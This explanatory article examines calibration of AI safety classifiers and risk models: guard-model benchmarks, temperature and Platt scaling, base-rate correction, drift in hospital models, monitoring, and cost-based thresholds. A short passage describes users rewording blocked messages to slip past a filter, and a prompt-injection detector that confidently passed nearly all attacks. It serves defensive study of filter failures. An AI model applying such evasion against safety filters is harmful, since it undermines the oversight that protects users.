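| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 |

The correction cut the token ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperatures this high mean the raw scores were extreme. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. Llama's ECE was still 0.118 afterwards, about as high as OLMo's before correction, probably because Llama's main fault is a bias towards flagging, and no temperature can move a score across 0.5.

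The models' tendency to flag too much or too little may come partly from the letters that stand for the answers. When Hu swapped the letters, so that A meant "don't flag", the share of benign items that Llama flagged in one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%. In another benchmark, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral acts to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Across four models and three benchmarks, the swap reversed the direction of the errors in four of twelve cases, all for Gemma and OLMo. Rewording the instructions reversed it in only one. A preference for one letter adds a constant to every logit, the kind of bias that contextual calibration is meant to remove, though Hu didn't test that method. A correction fitted with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another prompt that asks the same question.

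### Token probabilities or written confidence

Before any correction, the written confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models, but the token probabilities were better at showing which verdicts were wrong. Hu measured how well each score did this with AURC, which sorts the items by confidence and averages the error rate over the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to all of them. A lower AURC is better. The lower ECE alone therefore doesn't show that asking a model how sure it is works better than looking at its logits.

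| Model | Written confidence | Token probability | Agreement among five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.152 | 0.137 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.305 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.329 | 0.300 | 0.427 |

The last column comes from a third method, in which Hu had each model answer five times and counted how often the answers agreed. This count and a number from 1 to 10 can each take only a few values, so many items are tied.

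Token probabilities are a better starting point than written confidence because a developer can correct a score's scale afterwards but not its ranking. After Hu rescaled the token probabilities with a single temperature, their expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than that of the written confidence for every model except OLMo. The comparison is a little unfair to the written confidence, which Hu didn't correct. Developers have to use written confidence when the provider hides the token probabilities, as with GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu ran for reference.

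### Dedicated guards and general models

Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the one about immoral acts because guards aren't built to judge those. The general models had an average ECE of 0.205 on these six, compared with 0.076 for Aegis, 0.092 for WildGuard, 0.155 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.178 for ShieldGemma. The guards also wrongly flagged fewer benign items, between 4% and 19%, versus an average of 33% for the general models.

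Some of the guards' advantage may come from WildGuard and Aegis having been trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. On the benchmarks without a known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still lower than the general models'. But ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses are texts outside that policy.

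The two studies report similar ECEs for Llama Guard 3, 0.155 in Hu and an average of 0.161 on prompts in the study by Liu and colleagues. Their results for Aegis differ more, at 0.076 in Hu and at least 0.220 in Liu and colleagues. HarmBench accounts for part of that difference. The permissive version of Aegis had an ECE of 0.594 on that set, and leaving it out would lower the version's average from 0.220 to 0.157. ECE depends on the texts tested and the share of them that are harmful (half, in Safety-Flag), so a service can't assume a guard will get the same figure on its own messages.

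Most of the models in both studies are also old. The general models in Safety-Flag belong to generations such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which their makers have since replaced, and the original Llama Guard dates from 2023. Safety-Flag also omits borderline statements from one of its benchmarks, ToxiGen, in which people rated statements from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Hu counted ratings of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as harmful, and left out the statements rated 3, so calibration on ToxiGen wasn't tested for the cases where a score near 0.5 would be most appropriate.

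### Decision models on safety data

Companies that sell decision models promise calibrated scores, so independent tests matter more than usual. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 public datasets, a total of about 346,000 requests, for less than $10. They wrote one question template for each dataset, fixed it before the test and gave Jev no examples. They sent the same requests to two newer open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and computed scores from those models' answer tokens.

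The table gives the ECE on four safety datasets, calculated from the score for "yes", not the confidence in the chosen answer. For datasets with several questions, it gives the ECE for the first.

| Dataset | Examples | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 940 | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 1,680 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
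| Prompt injections | 116 | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.322 |

Most of these figures are far lower than those for the older models. On ToxiGen, where the comparison is closest, the six general models in Safety-Flag had ECEs between 0.117 and 0.410. Better models don't explain the whole gap, because Hu used only 200 ToxiGen items and a different prompt, and small samples raise the ECE. Gemma-4-E4B, at 0.155, did little better than Gemma-2-9B at 0.174. The ToxicChat figures make all three models look better calibrated than they are, because only a small minority of its messages are toxic, and a model that scores nearly everything close to 0 will have a low ECE there.

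Jev had a 98% chance of scoring a random prompt injection above a random harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the injections, because it scored the rest too low. Since the ranking was nearly perfect, recalibrating the scores on a few labelled examples could largely fix this.

The direction of Jev's errors depended on the type of question. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, its scores were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when 51.8% of the correct answers were yes. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels for each text, such as 28 emotions or eight kinds of harmful content, its scores were too high, averaging 0.209 when only 4.1% of the labels applied. They explain that Jev answers each question in isolation, so its scores don't reflect that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply. Both open models made the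 same mistake. A moderation service that asks a separate question about each category of harm is therefore likely to get scores that are too high for the rare categories.

For questions with several fixed options, Jev was overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets, mostly by a little. Its ECE was highest where its accuracy was lowest, reaching 0.279 on an emotion-labeling dataset where it was right 58.5% of the time. Averaged over the 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question, ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. A developer who can run Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and read its answer tokens therefore gets about the same calibration as from a product sold for that purpose.

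Scores from answer tokens ignore any probability a model puts on other tokens, but that probability was usually small in these results. With a prompt that told the models to reply only with the option's code, the median share of probability on the permitted codes was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and it was at least 0.93 for 99% of questions.

Jev may have seen some of the test questions in training. It did better on the calculation-heavy subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU than on the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses and both open models showed the opposite pattern. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation, and advise caution about Jev's results on other long-established English benchmarks. A model that has memorised a dataset's labels would also look better calibrated on that dataset than on new messages.

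### Jev against human judges of search results

A harder test of Jev's calibration comes from search engines. In November 2026, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond Ranking*, compared its scores with the judgments of human assessors, who had graded on a four-point scale how well each passage answered a query. A passage counted as relevant if it got one of the top two grades. Jev received the assessors' definitions of the grades, and its score was the total probability it gave to the top two.

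On 2,786 pairs from the 2021 edition of the data, only 66% of those that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, and its ECE was 0.211. Jev was not unusual, since the share above 0.9 was 64% for an older language model (FLAN-UL2) and 42% for a small search model (MiniLM). Search relevance is not a safety task, but in both, people apply a written scale with a cutoff between neighbouring levels, and a model that sets the cutoff slightly lower than they do will return scores that are too high.

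Zhuang and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 edition and applied it unchanged to the 2021 edition, which had new queries and a new collection of passages.

| Jev on the 2021 pairs | Raw | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.147 |
| Log loss | 1.315 | 0.478 |

The correction removed about half of the ECE, but scores near the top of the range were still somewhat too high. On four collections from other subject areas, the same correction lowered Jev's log loss each time but raised its average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214, so the correction values that suited one kind of search didn't fit another.

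The wording of the question had a large effect on the raw scores but very little on the corrected ones. A simpler two-level question raised Jev's raw Brier score from 0.213 to 0.322. After a separate correction for each question, the score was 0.147 for the original and 0.156 for the simpler one. Six other wordings had raw Brier scores from 0.196 to 0.308, and all came within 0.006 of the original question's score after correction. A developer who rewrites a question should therefore expect to refit the correction, but need not worry much about the exact wording.

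### Graded scores and scores of exactly 0 or 1

Jev's log loss was high mainly because it returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 pairs and was wrong on 158 of them. To keep the log loss finite, Zhuang and colleagues replaced each 0 or 1 with a number one millionth away from it. Each of the 158 wrong answers then has a log loss of 13.8, and together they contribute about 0.78 of Jev's average log loss of 1.315.

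Rounding makes Jev's log loss look worse than it is. Jev gives its probabilities to two decimals, so a printed 1.00 can stand for 0.995. If its probabilities were limited to between 0.005 and 0.995, each of those mistakes would have a loss of 5.3 and the log loss would be about 0.83. That is still higher than the log losses of two open decision models in the same test, Cloudflare's Clef-flash (0.596) and Perplexity's pplx-decider (0.611). All three models had nearly the same ECE (0.211 for Jev and 0.212 for the other two), so comparing ECE alone would miss the difference.

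Google's decision model seems to give less extreme scores. Willison (2026) asked it four yes/no questions about a short video of a giant robot and got 0.92 for whether it showed a robot, 0.05 for a dragon, 0.92 for the USA and 0.08 for France. According to Willison, Jev and OpenAI's model return 1.0 or 0.0 for yes/no questions. That may be true of easy questions like these, but Jev also returns intermediate scores. It gave 0.89 and 0.07 for the customer with failing payouts, and in the search test its scores were between 0 and 1 for 64% of the pairs.

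Four answers are too few to show which style is better calibrated. A score of 0.92 is too low if a model is always right about robots in videos, but correct if it is wrong once in twelve times. Under log loss, a model that always gives its answer 0.995 does better than one that always gives it 0.92 if fewer than about 2.8% of the answers are wrong. Choi and Yu call the Google model's decisions calibrated, but a developer can check that only with labelled examples of the intended task.

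### How training affects the score

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, with cross-entropy as the penalty. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so this stage favours accurate probabilities. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to how good its answers are. Deußer and colleagues note that earlier studies found language models reasonably well calibrated after the first stage and less so after the later ones.

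A simple case shows how a reward can do this. Take the ten similar messages of which staff marked three harmful. Supervised fine-tuning, which applies cross-entropy to the label token, moves the score to 0.3. Now suppose that the developer uses reinforcement learning and pays a reward of 1 when the model's answer matches the label. If the model answers "harmful" with probability p, its average reward is

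0.3p + 0.7(1 - p) = 0.7 - 0.4p

which is highest at p = 0. Each step of training therefore lowers the logit, and the score drifts towards 0 even though three in ten of these messages are harmful. If seven in ten were harmful, the score would drift towards 1. This is the fault of the absolute-error penalty, which also had its lowest value at 0 for these messages. A model trained in this way can make the best possible decisions and still return scores that say nothing about how close each decision was. Developers can limit the drift by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, but the target itself remains wrong for anyone who wants a probability.

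When a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the score comes from a token at the end, after the model has argued for one side, so it reflects how well the verdict follows from the argument. Suppose a model reasons about the milk joke ten times, concluding "harmful" six times with a score of 0.99 and "harmless" four times with a score of 0.01. Each score is close to 0 or 1, but their average is about 0.60.

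In Safety-Flag, reasoning didn't make the scores more extreme. Hu included a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and computed its score from the verdict it gave after reasoning. Its ECE was 0.109 and its accuracy 82%, compared with 0.368 and 54% for the ordinary version. This was a single run, and it didn't test reinforcement learning, because the model was trained to imitate another model's text rather than rewarded for correct verdicts.

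## What happens to the scores when the data change?

Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on the population it is applied to, including the base rate. Half the texts in Safety-Flag are harmful, for example, while on a real chat service the share might be 1%. A filter whose scores match the frequency of harmful texts in Safety-Flag will greatly overstate the risk on that service.

### The base-rate correction

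Suppose engineers test a perfectly calibrated filter on 10,000 messages, of which 5,000 are harmful. It gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.80, and 800 of these are harmful. That is 16% of all the harmful messages and 4% of the harmless ones. The service then runs the filter on 100,000 live messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. If those percentages stay the same, 160 harmful messages and 3,960 harmless ones score 0.80, so only 3.9% of the messages with this score are harmful.

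Bayes' rule turns the count into a formula. If π is the base rate, then among messages with score s,

odds of harmful = π/(1 - π) × P(s | harmful)/P(s | harmless)

The last fraction compares how often harmful and harmless messages get the score s. It is 16%/4%, or 4, in the example. A new base rate changes only the first factor, so

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds)/(old base-rate odds)

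When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the odds of a yes fall from 1 to 1/99, so the odds of a yes at every score fall by a factor of 99.

| Score | Odds on half-harmful data | Odds at a 1% base rate | Actual chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.040 | 3.9% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 | 91% |

The correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from each logit, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = -4.6. The ranking stays the same. On a reliability diagram, the curve for the uncorrected scores lies below the diagonal and stays near the bottom until the scores get very close to 1.

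The formula assumes that only the share of harmful messages has changed, and that harmful and harmless messages each look as they did before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, and other researchers call it label shift. The assumption often fails for benchmarks, because their developers include harmless texts that look dangerous, while most harmless live messages are ordinary texts such as shopping lists. If live harmless messages score 0.80 only a tenth as often as those in the test set, then 396 of them get that score instead of 3,960, and the chance that a message with that score is harmful is 29%, not 3.9%. The corrected score is therefore only a first estimate until staff have labelled some live messages.

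A service that doesn't know its base rate can estimate it from unlabelled messages under the same assumption. It corrects the scores using a guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This procedure estimates the base rate by maximum likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that this approach beat two methods that require retraining, provided the scores were first well calibrated on the original data. A new kind of harmless message can raise the estimate even when harm hasn't increased.

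### Balanced data

Developers often balance their data because a random sample contains too few of the rare cases. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses two image benchmarks in which 38.1% and 43.0% of items are unsafe. It compares averaging a model's scores over several prompts with using the single best prompt, across 14 model-benchmark pairs. At the original base rates, averaging gave a clearly lower ECE for 12 pairs. After the data were reweighted to 5% unsafe, averaging was clearly better for only 10, and the single prompt was clearly better for the other four. The base rate of the test set could therefore change which method a developer chooses.

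*Baszta* (2026) describes an extreme case, a Polish safety classifier whose developers first fitted temperatures and thresholds on a benchmark with no safe text. Those settings did not carry over to ordinary data. The developers refitted them on 4,522 texts, 1,741 of them safe, and the classifier then wrongly flagged 5.5% of the safe texts. But 62% of that set is harmful. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, the same false alarm rate would produce about 5,400 false alarms per 100,000 messages, compared with at most 1,000 correct flags.

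Many developers also rebalance the training data. They drop some common cases (undersampling), duplicate rare ones (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between two similar real ones. Others give rare cases more weight in the loss. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review, describes a model trained with each person who died by suicide weighted 124 times as heavily as each person who did not. With that weight, someone with a true risk of 1 in 125 would get a score of 0.5.

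van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the effect on models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They trained logistic regression on 2,695 premenopausal women, 19% of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested it on 674 others. Without rebalancing, the calibration intercept, the amount that has to be added to every logit to match the observed total, was 0.06. After the three kinds of resampling it was between -1.32 and -1.50. The base-rate formula predicts -1.44 for a change from 19.2% to 50%.

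All the models ranked the women about equally well, each with a 0.79 to 0.80 chance of scoring a random malignant case above a random benign one. At a threshold of 0.5, the model without rebalancing detected only 31% of malignant tumours, which is the usual argument for resampling. Lowering its threshold to 0.192 had about the same effect as rebalancing. Either way, the models detected 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and correctly classified 74% to 78% of benign ones.

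The researchers also simulated 24 situations, with 2,000 runs of each. The median intercepts were again close to what the formula predicts:

| Share of yes cases before rebalancing | Predicted intercept | Median intercept after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | -0.85 | -0.7 or lower |
| 10% | -2.20 | -2.1 or lower |
| 1% | -4.60 | -4.5 or lower |

Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the medians back to between -0.07 and 0.03. SMOTE had also made the scores too extreme, and refitting the intercept did not correct that.

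Later work covers more kinds of model. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, found in simulations that rebalancing made several types of machine learning model overestimate risk, and that recalibration could not always correct this. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models for ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing barely changed how the models ranked patients, but it raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had, undersampling raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, compared with 0.038 for predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

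In the same diabetes model, the intercept was -3.42 after undersampling and -3.27 after oversampling, close to the predicted -3.18, but -1.81 after SMOTE. SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, so the assumption behind the formula fails. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the formula to a model trained with SMOTE, and the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression fitted on held-out data corrected the scores.

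Rebalancing can also make calibration tests misleading. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined 300 randomly chosen applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test set. The test data then have the same artificial base rate as the training data, so a model can look calibrated on the test set but overstate the risk for real patients.

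### New kinds of input

The mix of messages can change even if the meaning of "harmful" does not. A classifier that returned the true probability for every message would stay calibrated, but a real one is often right only on average. In the earlier example, a score of 0.75 covered equal numbers of trash talk messages between players (40% harmful) and messages to strangers (90% harmful), so the correct score was 0.65. If trash talk grows to nine in ten of these messages, the correct score falls to 0.45, and a correction the service fitted last year will be wrong. The points on a reliability diagram can move up or down, depending on which kind of message becomes more common.

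In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on inputs increasingly different from the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. They also used 37 million online advertising records, from which a network predicts whether a user clicks, and randomly replaced a growing share of the categories in each record. The table gives the ECE over all distorted versions.

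| Data | | No correction | One temperature | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted data, worked well on mildly distorted images, but the error grew quickly as the distortions got stronger. On the ad-click data, it did worse than no correction. A text network trained to sort posts from ten newsgroups was also given posts from ten others, where none of its answers could be right. Temperature scaling barely lowered its confidence. When accuracy falls while confidence stays high, the line on a reliability diagram gets flatter.

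These networks are old and the distortions are artificial, so the numbers don't transfer to a current guard model. But the failure occurred because a temperature fitted on familiar inputs contains no information about unfamiliar ones, and that reason still applies.

### A new definition or new labellers

If a service tightens its policy, the correct answer for some messages changes from no to yes while their scores stay the same. In the earlier model of labeller disagreement, moving the policy line from severity 5 to severity 4 adds 1 to every true logit, so a message that scored 0.27 should now score 0.50. Every point on the reliability diagram rises above the diagonal, and adding 1 to the filter's logits corrects the scores. But if the new policy bans something the old one ignored, such as unlicensed medical advice, those messages may score near 0, like ordinary chat, and the service has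 to retrain the filter to separate the two.

New labellers can have a similar effect under an unchanged policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model, re-examined 1,420 of the model's apparent mistakes on English benchmarks. Of the texts that were labelled harmful but that the model classified as safe, the paper judged 77% to be mislabelled, including obvious exaggeration and harmless jokes. The developers had an interest in this result and checked only the labels that disagreed with their model, so the figure is weak evidence about the benchmarks' labels overall.

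A revision that large can make a score that looked too low look too high. In the example of 1,000 held-out messages, staff marked 50 of the 500 messages scored 0.05 as harmful, so the score was half the observed share of 10%. If a second team judged 77% of those 50 harmless, about 12 would remain, and the score would be about twice the observed share of 2.4%.

### Users who adapt to the filter

People whose messages a filter blocks may reword them until they get through. Harmful messages then move from high scores to low ones. Suppose 500 messages score 0.05 and 25 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. If 50 harmful messages that used to score 0.95 now score 0.05 too, the harmful share rises to 75 of 550, or 14%, and the left end of the reliability diagram rises above the diagonal. The base-rate correction doesn't help, because rewording changes the scores of harmful messages but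 not their number.

Calibration error measured over all traffic can hide poor calibration on the attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a detector of malicious instructions whose calibration error was 0.062 over a whole test set but 0.907 on the attacks alone. An error of 0.907 on the attacks means that the detector confidently passed nearly all of them.

### Outcomes seen only for flagged cases

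Many services get labels only for messages that the filter flags, because moderators review nothing else. The reliability diagram then has no points below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, moderators checking the five-score filter would review 350 of its 1,000 messages. Based on the scores, 267.5 of these should be harmful, but the moderators would find 235. They might then lower all the scores, which would make the low ones less accurate because those were already too low. The 650 unreviewed messages include 95 harmful ones, 29% of all the harmful messages.

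The ovarian tumour data have the same problem. They include only women who had surgery, because doctors needed the removed tissue to tell whether a tumour was malignant. A model can be calibrated for these women and still be miscalibrated for those whom surgeons decided not to operate on.

Acting on a score can also change the label. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as having sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert from the model could prompt those orders and so make its prediction look right. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when the hospitals introduced the model, which is some reassurance, but they had already been using alerts from an older version.

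### Risk scores in hospitals

The best-known example of a risk score that failed at new sites is the first version of the sepsis model from the software company Epic, which was released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of US hospitals. According to Wong and colleagues, studies at several health systems found that it ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. It ranked patients better than the first version at all four, but the same score still meant different things at different systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37.

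A change in the base rate is sometimes the main cause of miscalibration. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns a complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, that affected 2.4% of patients at a centre in Suzhou and 9.7% at one in Fuzhou. The paper attributes its model's miscalibration to this difference, a factor of 4.4 in the odds, and refits only the intercept. In other cases, the logits are also on the wrong scale. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* still ranked patients well at a new site, but only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope, the number by which the logits should be multiplied, was 0.304, so they were about three times too large.

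Scores can also go wrong over time in the same hospital. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares the calibration slope with AUROC, the usual measure of ranking. Both are ideally 1.

| System predicts | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later |
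|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Bad outcome, from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

In the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while the ranking barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Worse calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in patient demographics. These associations, from four systems, don't prove that the missing data caused the decline.

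Drift is sometimes simpler. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used intensive care records from 2010 to 2020 in Silesia, Poland. On later patients, the slopes stayed near 1 and the ranking held up, but the model predicted too many deaths. Re-estimating the intercept would fix this, but when slopes fall, as in Kopanitsa's table, the slope needs re-estimating too.

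### Keeping the check current

The service needs labels for a random sample of live traffic that includes messages the filter let through. It can label a larger share of the flagged messages if it weights the results to correct for that. Suppose the filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages in a week. Staff label 500 of the flagged messages and find 200 harmful, then label 1,500 of the unflagged messages and find 3 harmful.

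Each labelled message is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, to account for the messages that weren't sampled. A flagged message counts for 4 and an unflagged one for about 65. The estimated number of harmful messages is 200 × 4 + 3 × 65.3, or about 996, a base rate of 1%. Without weights, the estimated base rate would be 203 in 2,000, or 10%. But the estimate of 196 missed messages is based on only three labels and could easily be off by 100 or more.

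*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) states that this weighting requires every case to have some chance of selection. Weighting cannot make up for a group that staff never sample.

Weights also matter for the ECE and Brier score, since both are averages over all traffic. They matter less for a correction fitted to the scores. Staff chose messages by score, so the share of harmful messages at each score is the same in the sample as in the traffic. But a Platt map can't match that share exactly at every score, and without weights it would fit the flagged messages best.

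If engineers choose cases by label instead, they have to adjust the odds. For example, if they keep every harmful message and one in 50 harmless ones, they must divide the resulting odds of harm by 50. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version of this correction for sampling rates that vary with the input.

A service that tests its filter's calibration every day and reacts whenever p is below 0.05 would expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the filter stays well calibrated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a test that keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a CUSUM chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence against calibration until the total crosses a threshold, so it can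 detect slow drift that no single day's data would reveal.

Labels can arrive too late for any of these tests. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks, whereas staff could have seen missing inputs immediately. A chat service can similarly check the distribution of its scores every day. A sudden change is a good reason to label an extra sample, though it doesn't show whether the scores are wrong.

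When a check fails, the service refits the correction on the new labels, or retrains the filter if new kinds of harm get low scores. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which tests ways to monitor and update safety classifiers, permanently assigns each labelled message to either training or calibration, so the update is never trained on the messages used to calibrate it.

How often to retrain a model depends on how fast the data change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several years of use and compared weekly retraining with no retraining. Both the ECE (0.031 vs 0.052) and the Brier score (0.113 vs 0.123) were lower with weekly retraining than without it.

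## What can be decided from a calibrated score?

Some decisions don't need calibrated scores. If a moderator works down a queue from the highest score, any recalibration that preserves the ranking leaves the queue in the same order. A threshold that only has to limit false alarms doesn't need calibration either, provided the service has labelled messages to set it with. Suppose the service is willing to flag at most 10% of harmless messages. Of the 1,000 held-out messages used for the five-score filter's reliability diagram, 670 were harmless, and 65 of those (9.7%) scored 0.75 or higher. The service can therefore flag every message that scores at least 0.75, which catches 185 of the 330 harmful ones. If every score were halved, a threshold of 0.375 would flag the same messages.

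Counting does depend on the scores' values. A manager who adds up the scores to estimate how many harmful messages arrived last week needs the total to match the actual number, as it does for the five-score filter, but doesn't need every score to be right.

Comparing cases across categories requires more than the right order within each category. Suppose one classifier scores messages for harassment, another scores them for threats of self-harm, and a single team reviews both. If the harassment scores are calibrated but the self-harm scores are half what they should be, each category is still ordered correctly. In the merged queue, though, a self-harm message with a 60% chance of being a true case scores 0.30 and waits behind harassment messages with a 35% chance.

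### A threshold from costs

A calibrated score also lets a service work out a threshold from what its mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the chance that a message is harmful. Flagging the message costs (1 - p)F on average, because it is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Letting it through costs pM on average. Flagging is cheaper when pM is larger than (1 - p)F, which happens when

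p > F/(F + M)

The threshold for flagging a message is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so neither has to be measured on its own. If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Among 100 messages that each have a 5% chance of being harmful, flagging them all causes about 95 false alarms. Passing them all causes about 5 misses, which are as bad as 100 false alarms, so flagging is slightly better.

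A threshold of 0.5 is right only when a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. A developer who leaves a decision model at this default is therefore treating them as equally bad, probably without meaning to.

The rule treats p as the true chance of harm, so it fails when the score is overconfident. The table shows what happens when a filter's logits are twice as large as they should be.

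| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold from the rule | True chance of harm at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.18 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

This filter lets through messages with up to an 18% chance of being harmful. That limit would be right if a miss were only about 4.5 times worse than a false alarm, but here a miss is 20 times worse. A developer who tests only at a threshold of 0.5 won't notice the problem.

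Miscalibration also does harm at the high end of the scale in the five-score filter. Suppose the service deletes messages automatically and considers a wrongful deletion nine times as bad as a harmful message left up. The rule gives a threshold of 0.90, so the filter deletes the 150 messages scored 0.95. Of these, 30 are harmless, and deleting them is as bad as leaving up 270 harmful messages. Deleting none of the 150 would have left up only 120 harmful messages.

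A service with enough labelled messages can choose a threshold without the rule by trying every threshold on those messages and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This works even with miscalibrated scores, because it uses only how the scores rank the messages, but the service has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. With calibrated scores, it only has to recalculate the fraction.

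When one kind of error is much worse than the other, scores also need to be precise near 0 or 1. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.001. Jev gives scores to only two decimals, which is too coarse for that threshold.

### How Anthropic flags conversations

Anthropic's system for finding misuse of its chatbot Claude uses a limit on false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude says whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation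 and writes only a few more tokens.

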